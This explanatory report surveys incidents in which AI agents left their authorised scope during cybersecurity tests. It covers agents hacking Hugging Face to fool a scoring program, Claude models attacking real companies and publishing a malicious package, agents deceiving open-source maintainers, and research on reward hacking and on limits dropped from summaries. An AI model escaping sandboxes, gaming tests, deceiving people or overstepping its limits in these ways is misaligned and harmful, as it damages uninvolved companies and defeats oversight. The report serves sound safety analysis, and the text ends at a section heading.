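The agents were trying to pass the test. In its first statement, in July, OpenAI (2026) said they had gone to Hugging Face for the test's solutions. According to METR's reading of the records, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scoring program would also check how they had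 obtained the flag. OpenAI's version of the program did not include that check, and the break-in, which involved hundreds of agents, did not improve their scores.

Agents also entered systems other than Hugging Face's. On 9 July an agent took over an application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. It found nothing useful for its task, but the agents gained a base for later attacks. OpenAI's July updates also list four accounts, on four outside services, that agents entered with credentials left exposed on the internet. The agents used one account to relay traffic and another to store data, and only read the contents of the other two.

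The attack on Hugging Face itself began on 11 July. Agents ran their own commands on 41 of the company's production servers, took complete control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios. They also obtained credentials for the company's messaging platform. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol copied some private test data into a public dataset.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes unauthorised access to "a limited set of internal datasets" and several credentials. The company had found no sign that anyone had altered its public models and datasets, and was still checking whether the intruder had reached customers' data. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). The known damage is the exposed data and the work of cleaning up, which included rebuilding servers and replacing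 credentials. That is modest for an intruder with so much access, though Hugging Face had no control over how the agents would use it.

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, when its monitoring software flagged it. The software uses a language model to sort warning signs from routine activity. The company shut the intruder out, reported the matter to the police and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI, which had still not connected the attack with its own test, contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

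Meanwhile OpenAI's agents had turned to the company's internal systems, which were also outside their scope. By 19 July they had administrator access to part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from the company's security monitoring tool. An alert that day led OpenAI to begin stopping the test runs. It traced the Hugging Face attack to its agents on 20 July and said so publicly on 21 July. It then deactivated the research model, encrypted it and restricted access to it.

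The attack on Hugging Face had already shrunk by then, partly because many agents' runs ended early on 12 July. METR does not know why they ended. The attack might have been larger if the runs had continued.

Outside evidence for this account is stronger on what the agents did than on the damage they caused. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could black out confidential details, though the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and describe those agents as often unreliable. Their investigation did not cover how far the breach went, and the main evidence on that is OpenAI's report and Hugging Face's disclosure. Hugging Face described the intrusion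 before it knew whose agents were responsible, so its original account was not based on OpenAI's.

OpenAI writes that it had tested and validated the sandbox. Stephen Casper, a Harvard professor of public policy, said after the first disclosure that the test appeared "not particularly well sandboxed and not particularly well monitored", as quoted in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*. Both can be true. The agents needed flaws that were unknown at the time, but OpenAI had connected their sandboxes to a service that could reach the internet, which made them easier to leave than sandboxes with no such connection.

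### A sales tool at WorkOS

A case from the autumn may be of the same kind. On 30 October, WorkOS, which supplies software infrastructure to developers, found that somebody had copied customer records in bulk from one of its internal sales tools. The unauthorised access had begun on 25 October. A security researcher later came forward to say that an AI agent had escaped from a sandbox during a cybersecurity test, according to Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS Says AI Agent Escaped Researcher's Sandbox and Pulled Customer Records* (2026). The researcher had been running the test with ARTEX, a toolset for using AI agents to probe computer systems for weaknesses, and had not intended any contact with WorkOS.

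WorkOS noticed unusually many queries to its customer database, traced them to the tool and removed the tool from the public internet. It also listed four gaps in its security that had let the agent in.

If the researcher's account is right, an agent left its sandbox and took real customers' data without anyone directing it to that company, and such accidents are not confined to the big AI laboratories. The theft of the records is well supported. The claim that the agent escaped is much less so, because it comes from the researcher who was running it, who has an obvious interest in calling the breach an accident. Criminals have used ARTEX for deliberate intrusions, according to Bot Mutiny, so its presence doesn't show whether this breach was accidental.

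### Anthropic's tests, where the barrier was missing

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its records for similar events. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found three incidents across six runs. The review had missed some transcripts, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, which brought the total to seven runs. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

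All four incidents occurred in capture-the-flag exercises built by Irregular, an outside testing company. Claude, Anthropic's model, was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration that neither company knew about had left the connection open. The models did not have to break out of anything. In the three incidents that Anthropic disclosed first, they got into the victims' systems with basic methods such as trying weak passwords.

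The authorised scope was less clear than at OpenAI. The instructions did not list the computers that Claude was allowed to attack or limit where it could look for the flag. But the exercise involved fictional companies on a practice network, so an attack on a real company was still out of scope.

The models included an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model. All ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic's released models have, though the three in the July report had their usual safety training.

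In Anthropic's initial assessment, Opus 4.7 did the most serious damage. The model's fictional practice target shared its name with a real company's web address. In four runs, the model had trouble reaching the practice target, found the real company online and broke into it. It took credentials and accessed a database with several hundred rows of live data. In a later assessment, Anthropic added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

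Mythos 5 harmed a company that it had not been targeting. It published a malicious package in PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software, expecting the fictional company to install it. To open the account it needed, it tried to obtain money for a phone number. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it before PyPI's automatic checks removed it. Anthropic now thinks that all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages to inspect them, which would make the harm narrower than it first appeared. But one of the systems leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to enter that company's live database. The run ended when its session timed out while the model was preparing another malicious package.

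The internal research model also failed to reach its practice target. It scanned roughly 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's application. In the January incident, the early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying to abandon its task and finding no way to do so. Anthropic has studied this incident less closely than the others and does not consider it more severe.

Nobody noticed any of this while it was happening. Each run lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, and the first two victims Anthropic reached about the July incidents had not detected the intrusions. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Bloomberg that many people in cybersecurity would regard this as "sloppy" and that an ordinary security company could face lawsuits for similar mistakes (Gallagher, Manson and Robertson, *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise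 concerns over US national security*).

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day it began the review, and notified the victims it could reach. At first it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because Claude had apparently mistaken real companies for part of the exercise. It has since withdrawn part of that explanation. In a later assessment, it concluded that the models had strong evidence they were on the real internet and tended to explain it away, and that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed.

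### The same fault in Meta's test

In August, Meta confirmed that its model Muse Spark had exploited a security flaw in another company's systems during a cybersecurity test. The model had also made changes inside the other company's system, according to a report by The Information summarised in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026). The other company's name is not public. Irregular, which ran the test, told Meta about the breach.

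Irregular called the incident "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed, and said it involved no sandbox escape or sophisticated attack. Meta promised a full account once it had the facts.

The four incidents at Anthropic and the one at Meta came from the same supplier's tests, so they should not count as five independent signs that test environments leak. They are more useful as evidence of how models behave when a connection is open by mistake, because models from two companies, with different training, attacked real targets in that situation.

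### Open internet access by design at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave agents internet access and switched off filters against misuse, according to *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026). No barrier failed or was missing by mistake. The limit was the agents' task, which was to solve a cybersecurity challenge, and they went beyond it.

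AISI examined 122 runs of seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project (software whose code anyone can read and propose changes to). It invented online identities to persuade the project's volunteer maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer rejected it. In other runs, agents contacted real people with malicious files and planted hidden instructions for AI coding tools, according to Scientific American.

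None of these attempts succeeded, and AISI knows of no harm to anyone. Its technical paper, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes, dates the activity to 25–28 July. Routine monitoring picked up unusual network traffic, and AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. On 1 October, AISI published an update on the security of its tests, including work still to be done.

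AISI's case shows an agent trying to deceive a real person to get into a system, and it shows that the behaviour was not specific to Irregular's tests. Because the attempt failed, the case does not add to the number of systems that agents have entered. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second testing organisation disclosed further cases on the same day as AISI, and that some of the models' attempts succeeded. Since AISI reports only failures, the successes presumably came from the other organisation's tests.

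AISI's 10 runs in 122 and Anthropic's six in 141,006 are not directly comparable because the totals cover different kinds of runs. AISI counted runs of particular challenges in which every agent could use the internet, while Anthropic counted every run in which it thought Claude might have been able to. Neither figure is a general rate at which agents attack other organisations' systems.

### Which agents stopped at a real target

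In Anthropic's first three incidents, only the internal research model stopped because its target was real. It had spent much of its run testing whether the internet was real and had wrongly concluded that it was a replica. Later it worked out that the computer it had entered had no connection with the exercise and ended the attack.

In July Anthropic presented the model's stopping as an encouraging sign, because the model was the newest of the three. Anthropic has since rerun the model from points in the same transcript, and in most of the reruns it continued the attack, so its stopping may have been luck. It also stopped too late to be safe, because it had already broken in.

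In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real system and carried on. In two of them, it treated the real company as part of the exercise in its written reasoning. Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing its package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then decided that the internet was simulated and published it. In AISI's case, it is uncertain how far Mythos 5 recognised that the people it was dealing with were real.

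Some of OpenAI's agents refused. One wrote that other agents were breaking into Hugging Face's servers, that this was "clearly unethical", and that it would not join. Another paused because its instructions did not cover attacks on an outside company. It resumed after a different agent posted permission to go ahead, which that agent had no authority to give.

Refusals seem to have been uncommon. About 500 of the 1,200 agents on the message board never took part in the attack, but METR found that by the afternoon of 11 July the vast majority of those then active were taking part. Most of the 500 had probably left by then. The agents that stayed out of the attack did not stop it, and OpenAI learned of it only from a security alert a week later.

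### How long it took people to notice

The delay between an agent's first unauthorised access and its discovery varied from a few days to most of a year.

| Case | Barrier to the internet | Who noticed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Present, overcome | Hugging Face | Days |
| WorkOS | Present, by the researcher's account | WorkOS | Five days |
| Anthropic, January incident | Missing by mistake | Anthropic | About seven months |
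| Anthropic, other three incidents | Missing by mistake | Anthropic | Up to about three months |
| Meta | Missing by mistake | Irregular | Unclear |
| AISI | None, by design | AISI | Three days at most |

The two most conspicuous intrusions, at Hugging Face and WorkOS, were the ones that the victims detected themselves. Hugging Face's logs held more than 17,000 recorded events, and WorkOS noticed the agent because it made so many queries. In Anthropic's case, a single Claude model used ordinary methods, and none of the companies that Anthropic was able to ask had noticed it. Anthropic found the breaches only because OpenAI's announcement prompted it to look. Gregory Allen, a former US Defense Department official, said in Bloomberg's report, "We actually have no idea how widespread autonomous AI hacking is".

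### From tests to ordinary use

The incidents show that general-purpose agents can get into systems that nobody built them for or connected them to, which is one part of the argument behind the fear. The Hugging Face case is the strongest evidence because both the victim and the developer confirm it.

These cases do not establish how likely this is when a customer uses a deployed agent for everyday work, because the agents had been told to hack something and the developers and testers had reduced their safeguards. OpenAI has since measured how often a model attacks surrounding computer systems during ExploitGym. The rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and software of the ordinary ChatGPT product. Anthropic reports that the cyber filters on a later model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked its three main incidents, and that a separate filter in its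 coding product, which checks an agent's actions as it works, would have blocked two of them. The company considers such behaviour unlikely when nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

These results are good reasons not to treat the incidents as a forecast for ordinary office use. But both companies were testing their own safeguards after the incidents, against behaviour they already knew about. A hundredfold reduction still leaves some risk, which depends on the starting rate and the number of agents running. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts offers some reassurance about other kinds of work, because it included many tests unrelated to hacking. However, the search covered the company's own tests and training, not what customers' agents do.

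Joshua Saxe, who formerly worked on AI cybersecurity at Meta, called the testing behind these accidents "totally normal" and said that people in the field had done the same for years. But he thought the models had become capable enough for a mistake in a test to affect real systems. That seems right, and it makes the accidents relevant outside the laboratory even if they only ever happen during tests. They harmed companies that had no part in the testing and could not opt out of it.

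There is less evidence for the popular image of AI spreading like an infection. Anthropic found no sign of a model pursuing a goal beyond its assigned exercise, coordinating with other agents or trying to evade oversight, and no model copied itself to another computer in the three incidents it first disclosed. OpenAI's agents moved from one system to the next, but the transcripts show that this was mostly connected with the test. The most common reason METR and Redwood found for agents joining the attack was to learn how the scoring program worked.

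OpenAI describes some agents that stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began to collect credentials and access because these might be useful to the group. Of all the cases, this is the closest to spreading for its own sake, but the group had formed to get its members through a test, and access to more computers was a means of doing so.

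## Why agents leave their authorised scope

People disagree about how much the agents were to blame for these break-ins. Willison called the attacks during AISI's test "entirely unsurprising", given how AISI had set it up. In October AISI published a follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which blames the model at least in part. Anthropic first blamed a badly configured test and later found fault with its models as well.

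The disagreement affects how well tighter sandboxes and narrower permissions can be expected to work. If agents leave their scope mainly because somebody left a way out, these measures should prevent most cases. If agents tend to look for ways out, they will also test the next barrier, and some will get through it.

### Disposition and opportunity in one formula

Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, describes both causes together. The paper, a single-author preprint, treats an agent's run as a series of attempts. At each attempt the agent may:

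- finish the task within its scope (probability s);
- make a safe stop (probability g);
- carry out an out-of-scope action (probability e);
- do none of these and go on to the next attempt.

An out-of-scope action happens only if the agent attempts one and its surroundings let it succeed. So e = a × b, where a is the probability that the agent makes an attempt and b is the probability that the attempt succeeds. Roughly, a measures disposition and b measures opportunity. If the surroundings block an attempt, the run continues and the agent can try again.

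Suppose these probabilities stay the same throughout the run, and let h = s + g + e, the probability that any given attempt ends it. The agent reaches attempt number t only if none of the earlier attempts ended the run, which has probability (1 − h)^(t − 1). Multiplying by e gives the probability of an out-of-scope action at exactly that attempt. Adding this up over K attempts gives the probability of an out-of-scope action within K attempts:

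(e/h) × (1 − (1 − h)^K)

With no limit on attempts, this becomes e/h.

In an invented example, an agent tries something out of scope on 2% of its attempts and succeeds half the time, so e is 1%. It finishes the task on 5% of attempts and stops safely on 3%. The table shows what happens if the task is impossible, so s is zero, and the effect of two remedies in that case.

| Situation | Within 10 attempts | With no limit |
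|---|---|---|
| Possible task | 6.8% | 11.1% |
| Impossible task | 8.4% | 25% |
| Impossible task, b halved | 4.3% | 14.3% |
| Impossible task, g doubled | 7.4% | 14.3% |

An impossible task is dangerous because the agent cannot complete it, and completing the task is the most common harmless way for a run to end. The run lasts longer, and the agent can only stop safely or leave its scope. If it never stops safely and nobody limits its attempts, it will eventually leave its scope, however small the chance on each attempt.

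Halving b and doubling g reduce the risk equally if the run has no limit. Within ten attempts, halving b helps much more because it halves the risk from the first attempt, while doubling g only helps by safely stopping runs that would have gone wrong later. An operator can also limit the number of attempts, and in this example a limit of five would keep the risk on an impossible task below 5%.

The risk also grows with the number of agents. If ten agents worked independently and each made ten attempts at an impossible task, the probability that at least one left its scope would be about 58%. This calculation doesn't apply directly to OpenAI's agents on ExploitGym, because they affected one another through their message board. Bouke leaves open whether sharing discoveries makes the risk higher or lower than it would be for independent agents.

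Treating a and b as constant is a simplification, because an agent that has failed twenty times may be more willing to try something forbidden than one that has just begun. Each probability also depends on both the agent and its surroundings. An agent is more likely to try to get past a restriction that looks weak, which raises a, and a more skilled agent gets past more restrictions, which raises b. OpenAI's agents escaped through previously unknown flaws, so the same sandbox might have held weaker agents. Bouke acknowledges that the split between a and b is not causal and calls the model "a measurement instrument rather than a theory".

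Attempts and successes are worth measuring separately. Bouke cites an experiment in which agents tried prohibited actions in 82% of runs and succeeded in 41%. In another, agents tried in 23 of 25 runs (92%) and succeeded in three (12%). Anyone who counted only successes would think the second group much better behaved, although it tried slightly more often.

### What the incident reports record

Bouke also audited 22 incidents published between January 2025 and September 2026. In 20 of them, an agent had an effect outside its authorised scope, and the other two were experiments whose effects stayed inside a sandbox by design. In 19, the agent could reach the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated.

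This seems to support those who blame the surroundings, but the sample is biased towards their view because there is usually no incident to report when a barrier holds. The reports are therefore weak evidence of how often agents try something out of scope and fail.

The incident reports contain more evidence about persistence. In 13 of the incidents the agent carried on when it could have stopped or asked for help, while five reports do not mention stopping. Google's Gemini stopped in all three of its intrusions once it recognised that the target was real, but by then it already had access. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task, but its abort command did not work, and it tried to give up seven more times. The probability of a safe stop therefore also depends partly on the agent's environment, because an agent that is willing to stop needs a way to do it.

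In six of the incidents, the agent could not complete its task within its authorised scope. In one of Anthropic's cases the practice target had expired after 24 hours, and in another the model had broken its own target. AISI reported that a faulty prompt led agents to believe, wrongly, that their task had no solution, which suggests that an agent may leave its scope if it merely believes the task is impossible. For nine incidents, the reports do not show whether the task was possible. The figure of six is also uncertain, because two separate readings of the reports agreed on whether the task was possible in only 55% of cases. Most of the disagreements were cases where an answer was inferred in one reading and recorded as "unknown" in the other.

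Only one of the 22 incidents, the deletion of a live database in July 2025, happened in ordinary customer use. But Bouke included only incidents reported by a developer, a tester or a public authority, which excludes customers' own accounts, such as Crane's of the deletion at PocketOS. AI laboratories and government testers have published detailed reports of their accidents, while most companies that use agents have not, so the audit cannot show that deployed agents rarely leave their scope.

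### Tasks that cannot be done

According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack, which Bouke quotes, the 198 tasks that no model had ever solved were 22% of ExploitGym but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. The 700 solved tasks made up the other 7%, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as a solved one to come up. Since there were only 198 unsolved tasks to discuss, the agents discussed at most 15 solved ones.

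The calculation assumes that both percentages refer to the same 898 tasks. It also counts tasks, not attempts. Agents work longer on tasks they can't solve, which gives them more chances to find the board, so each attempt at an unsolved task was not necessarily 47 times as likely to go wrong. Some of the 198 tasks may have been very hard but possible. The ratio also covers only posting on the board, which was out of scope but much less serious than breaking into another company. Even so, a ratio of 47 is hard to explain unless being stuck made agents look for help they were not allowed to have.

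Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes the behaviour as an extended form of reward hacking. Developers train models partly by trial and error, rewarding them when they succeed at a task. A model that finds an unintended way to earn the reward learns to use it. This could explain why an agent that cannot solve a task turns to the scoring program instead.

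*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) tested released models on programming problems after altering the automatic checks to contradict the written descriptions. The instructions told the models to follow the description, leave the checks alone, and stop and explain if they found a contradiction, so a model could pass only by cheating. Some models edited the checks, which was plainly out of scope. Others wrote code that recognised the check and returned the answer needed to pass.

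On one set of these tasks, based on real software projects, OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time. The instructions told the models to stop, but the software kept sending failed answers back for another try. When the researchers gave the models a phrase they could submit to call for a human and end the run, GPT-5's cheating rate fell to 9%, and the rate for o3, an older OpenAI model, fell from 49% to 12%.

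Bouke points out that the fall in cheating could have happened because the exit led models to stop before they cheated, or because its presence made them less inclined to cheat at all. The operator benefits equally either way. But the exit reduced cheating much less in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, which had the same tasks and the same option, so its effect depends on the model.

Zhong and colleagues also changed the models' instructions and their access to the checks. On shorter problems, stricter wording cut GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1%. On the larger software projects, a similar change only cut it from 66% to 54%. Hiding the checks brought cheating close to zero, but the models then did worse on ordinary, solvable tasks.

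These models date from 2025, and the percentages may not hold for their successors. *ScopeBench* (2026) applies the same idea to computer security, using tasks in which every permitted route is a dead end and the agent should stop safely. Testers can run the same task with the limits stated, to see whether the agent crosses them when told not to, and again with permission to use any means, to see whether it is capable of crossing them.

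### Limits that drop out of the agent's notes

An agent can also leave its scope because it no longer has its instructions. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and a long task produces more than that. The software around the agent therefore replaces older text with a summary, a process developers call compaction. The summary tends to record what the agent has done and what remains to be done, but it can easily omit what the agent must not do.

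*The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of such omissions on five models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, in simulated office and computing tasks such as sorting e-mail and moving data. Nobody told the agents to hack anything, and every task had a permitted solution. In some runs a summary left out the limits, and in some runs a forbidden action became available partway through. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent took a forbidden action, with 300 runs in each condition.

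| | No forbidden action available | Forbidden action available |
|---|---|---|
| Limits still in view | 0% | 9.33% |
| Limits left out of the summary | 0% | 55% |

The experiment's design guarantees the zeros in the left-hand column, because an agent cannot take an action that does not exist. The useful comparison is between 9.33% and 55%. Time pressure made less difference. When the limits were missing and a forbidden action was available, urgent deadlines raised the average rate from 49.3% to 60.7%, though the rate fell slightly for one of the five models.

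Ying and colleagues then tested agents on ten new kinds of task, with urgent deadlines and an opportunity to take a forbidden action in every run. Agents took the forbidden action in 62% of runs when the summary left out the limits, and in none when the limits were included. In one task, the agent had to prepare to restore an earlier version of a live system, then wait for a named person's approval. When the summary left out the approval requirement, the agent restored the earlier version in all 25 runs.

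Agents given summaries that kept the limits were as safe as those given the full text, with no violations in 100 runs. When the summaries dropped the limits, the researchers report that agents broke them in 87% of runs, but they tested only four kinds of task, chosen because agents had failed at them so often. The perfect results also call for some caution, because in the first experiment agents that could see the limits still broke them in 9.33% of runs.

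The researchers removed the limits on purpose, so the experiment does not show how often summaries leave them out in practice. However, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), a paper by AISI, notes that such summaries played a part in AISI's July incident and are common in long tasks.

An agent that breaks a rule missing from its notes is like a new employee whom nobody told about the rule. Much of the blame therefore lies with the agent's setup, and a simple remedy is to keep the limits in a fixed place that no summary can overwrite. But a careful employee would ask before changing a live system, even without a rule against it. When the limits were missing, the most cautious of the five models exceeded them in 30% of runs on the ten new tasks, and the least cautious did so in 92%.

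### What changes when only the model changes

Anthropic's reruns of its incidents give more direct evidence about disposition, because its researchers could change what a model saw. When they added clues that nobody had authorised Claude Opus 4.7's attack on the real company, it went ahead much less often. Mythos 5 had claimed to be in a simulation when it published its malicious package. Stronger signs that the internet was real made it more willing to acknowledge possible harm but barely changed what it did, and it stopped only when the proof was unambiguous.

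Anthropic calls this habit of explaining evidence away "biased reasoning". When separate copies of Mythos 5 were shown the same evidence without the earlier part of the run, they were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. Anthropic could not find a single cause in the model's training.

In a simulated copy of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two later models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The exercise was the same, so the difference must come from the models. Even so, Anthropic believes that none of the original incidents would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. That fits Bouke's product, in which reducing either a or b to zero prevents the harm.

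AISI used a similar method to test GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it, with the misuse filters switched off. The simulated scenarios gave the model a security challenge and an opportunity for a supply-chain attack (planting malicious code in software that other people will install). Most of the 90 scenarios in the main measurement began with a summary of earlier work, as if the agent had already been running for a long time.

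*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 in none. Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. It still occasionally completed an attack after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, so missing instructions cannot fully explain why it left its authorised scope.

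Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval, even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Asking helps an agent stop safely only if it waits for an answer from someone with the authority to give one.

OpenAI reports the opposite ranking of the two newest models from its own tests, with Astra less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI as saying that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. Both sets of results may be accurate, since a model can improve in the situations its developer tests and get worse in others. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System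 Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

### Why these percentages are not accident rates

AISI built its scenarios around a failure it had already seen, to find out whether a newer model would repeat it, so the 29.2% figure does not show how often Astra attacks strangers in its ordinary work. As in the July incidents, the model had a hacking challenge to solve and its filters were off. AISI says that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block this behaviour. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that AISI had also urged "caution and nuance" about its July incident.

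A model may behave differently if it notices it is in a simulation, which AISI considers the main limitation of its results. It may be more careful because it suspects a test, or more reckless because it thinks nobody can get hurt. In Anthropic's copy of the exercise, the two newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. That is some reason to expect them to behave better in reality, but Mythos 5 had also said its environment was simulated while it was on the real internet.

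The rate at which agents leave their scope also depends on how long the test lasts. The same invented agent, given an impossible task, leaves its scope in 8.4% of runs when it gets ten attempts and in 24.6% when it gets a hundred. Bouke examined 102 evaluations of AI agents and found that they counted attempts in 17 different units, from a single tool use to a minute of running time. In 79 of the evaluations, the published results do not distinguish an agent that ran out of attempts from one that failed.

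None of the 102 evaluations recorded everything the formula requires. Only 11 fully recorded the out-of-scope attempts that the agent's environment blocked. Without that record, nobody can tell whether an agent stayed in scope because it never tried to leave or because it was blocked. To apply the formula to ordinary use, the companies that run deployed agents would have to keep the same records, including how many tasks the agents attempted and how often the agents stopped or asked for help.

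## When a small error becomes a large failure

One deletion by an AI agent at PocketOS stopped work at car rental firms that had not chosen to use the agent. The intrusion at Hugging Face involved far more agents, but the known damage barely spread beyond the company. The third premise of the fear is that a small error can become a large failure. Sociologists and engineers have argued since the 1980s about which systems let this happen and whether anyone can prevent it.

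### Complexity and coupling

The argument began with the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Perrow, in *Accidents, Normal*, counts four failures there. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. Operators could easily have handled any one of them on its own. Together, the failures produced correct but misleading readings, and the operators made matters worse by following their training. More than half the reactor core melted, and all of it might have if someone who arrived two hours into the accident had not seen what was wrong.

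Charles Perrow, an American sociologist, explained the accident by two properties of the plant. One is interactive complexity, which means that parts can affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see or understand. Feedback loops, parts with several functions, and gauges that measure indirectly add to this complexity. By contrast, in a linear system such as an assembly line, a fault in the middle does not interact unexpectedly with one near the end.

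The other property is tight coupling, which means that work cannot wait, the steps have a fixed order, and substitutes exist only where designers provided them. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) write in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that a loosely coupled system can absorb a failure without becoming unstable. A system can have either property without the other. For example, a dam is tightly coupled but linear, and a university is complex but loosely coupled because it can replace an absent teacher.

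| System | Interactions | Coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Power grid | More linear than complex | Tight |
| Stock exchange | Complex | Tight |
| Hospital | Complex | Tight |
| Post office | Linear | Loose |

Perrow's chart includes the power grid and the post office, and elsewhere he names hospitals and financial systems as complex and tightly coupled. Tightly coupled systems leave little room to delay or reroute a step. A letter can wait a day or take another route, but surgeons cannot stop halfway through an operation and resume days later. AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents* (2019), a note on a US government patient-safety website, describes many healthcare organisations as complex but only hospitals as tightly coupled.

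The power grid is harder to classify. According to IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2018), operators can often replace one power source with another, which loosens the coupling. But a disturbance in Atlanta can show up in the grid's frequency in Albany, more than a thousand kilometres away, and such links between distant parts are a sign of complexity.

### Whether such accidents are inevitable

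Perrow called an accident "normal" if it arises from the combination of these properties. Such accidents may be rare, but he thought them inevitable because some small failures will eventually combine in a way nobody foresaw, and tight coupling will spread the result before anyone understands it. He concluded that society should redesign, shrink or abandon such systems if they could kill hundreds of people at once. In *Fukushima and the inevitability of accidents* (2011), Perrow accepts that regulation, training and design can always prevent more accidents, but holds that some systems remain too dangerous to exist.

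High-reliability theory began as a reply to Perrow. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and others studied organisations that had run hazardous operations for long periods with few accidents, including US air traffic control and aircraft carriers in peacetime. They attributed this record to technical expertise, attention to small problems and the priority these organisations gave to safety. They also thought such organisations could escape a dilemma Perrow had described. Tight coupling needs central control, because someone with a view of the whole has to respond at once, but complexity needs local control, because only people close to a fault can make sense of it. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) summarises the proposed solution, in which the centre sets the goals and the safety culture and people on the spot make the decisions.

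Perrow still maintained that normal accidents will happen whether or not an organisation follows high-reliability practices, according to *Reconciliation can lead to better application* (2009), a rejoinder by researchers who wanted to combine the two theories. He relied on the political scientist Scott Sagan, who tested both theories against accidents and near misses with US nuclear weapons and found high-reliability theory inadequate. Sagan argued that backups and safety devices can do more harm than good because they add complexity. Dulac and colleagues give an example from the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, where a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

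Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, criticize both normal accident theory and high reliability theory. Perrow's normal accident theory predicts many accidents with aircraft and nuclear weapons, but airlines had very few and no nuclear weapon had ever detonated by accident. Mining has always been dangerous, though his chart places it fairly low. Perrow admitted that he might have judged some systems' coupling partly from how often they had accidents, which would make the theory circular. High reliability researchers point to air traffic control, but it is safe largely because its designers kept it loosely coupled. They divided the sky into sectors and kept aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake. Its record therefore supports Perrow's account of what causes accidents, but not his pessimism about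 preventing them.

Direct tests of Perrow's theory are scarce. A 2012 comparison of three US power grids by Mazur and Metcalfe, described in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, found no relationship between a grid's size and its reliability, whereas Perrow's theory implies that larger, more integrated grids should do worse. But the data covered only 2007 to 2010, which left out the great blackout of 2003 and was too short a period to count accidents that happen decades apart. Such long intervals also weaken Perrow's conclusion, because the inevitability of an accident has little practical importance if it probably won't happen within the system's working life.

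Leveson and colleagues argue that engineers choose how tightly to couple a system, usually trading some safety for efficiency, so the risk belongs to a particular design rather than a whole industry. Their position is the most useful one for judging the fear, because it implies that "AI in the power grid" is too vague a description to base a risk estimate on. A model that drafts a maintenance schedule for engineers to read the following week adds much less coupling than one that can disconnect a power line.

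### A simple model of a cascade

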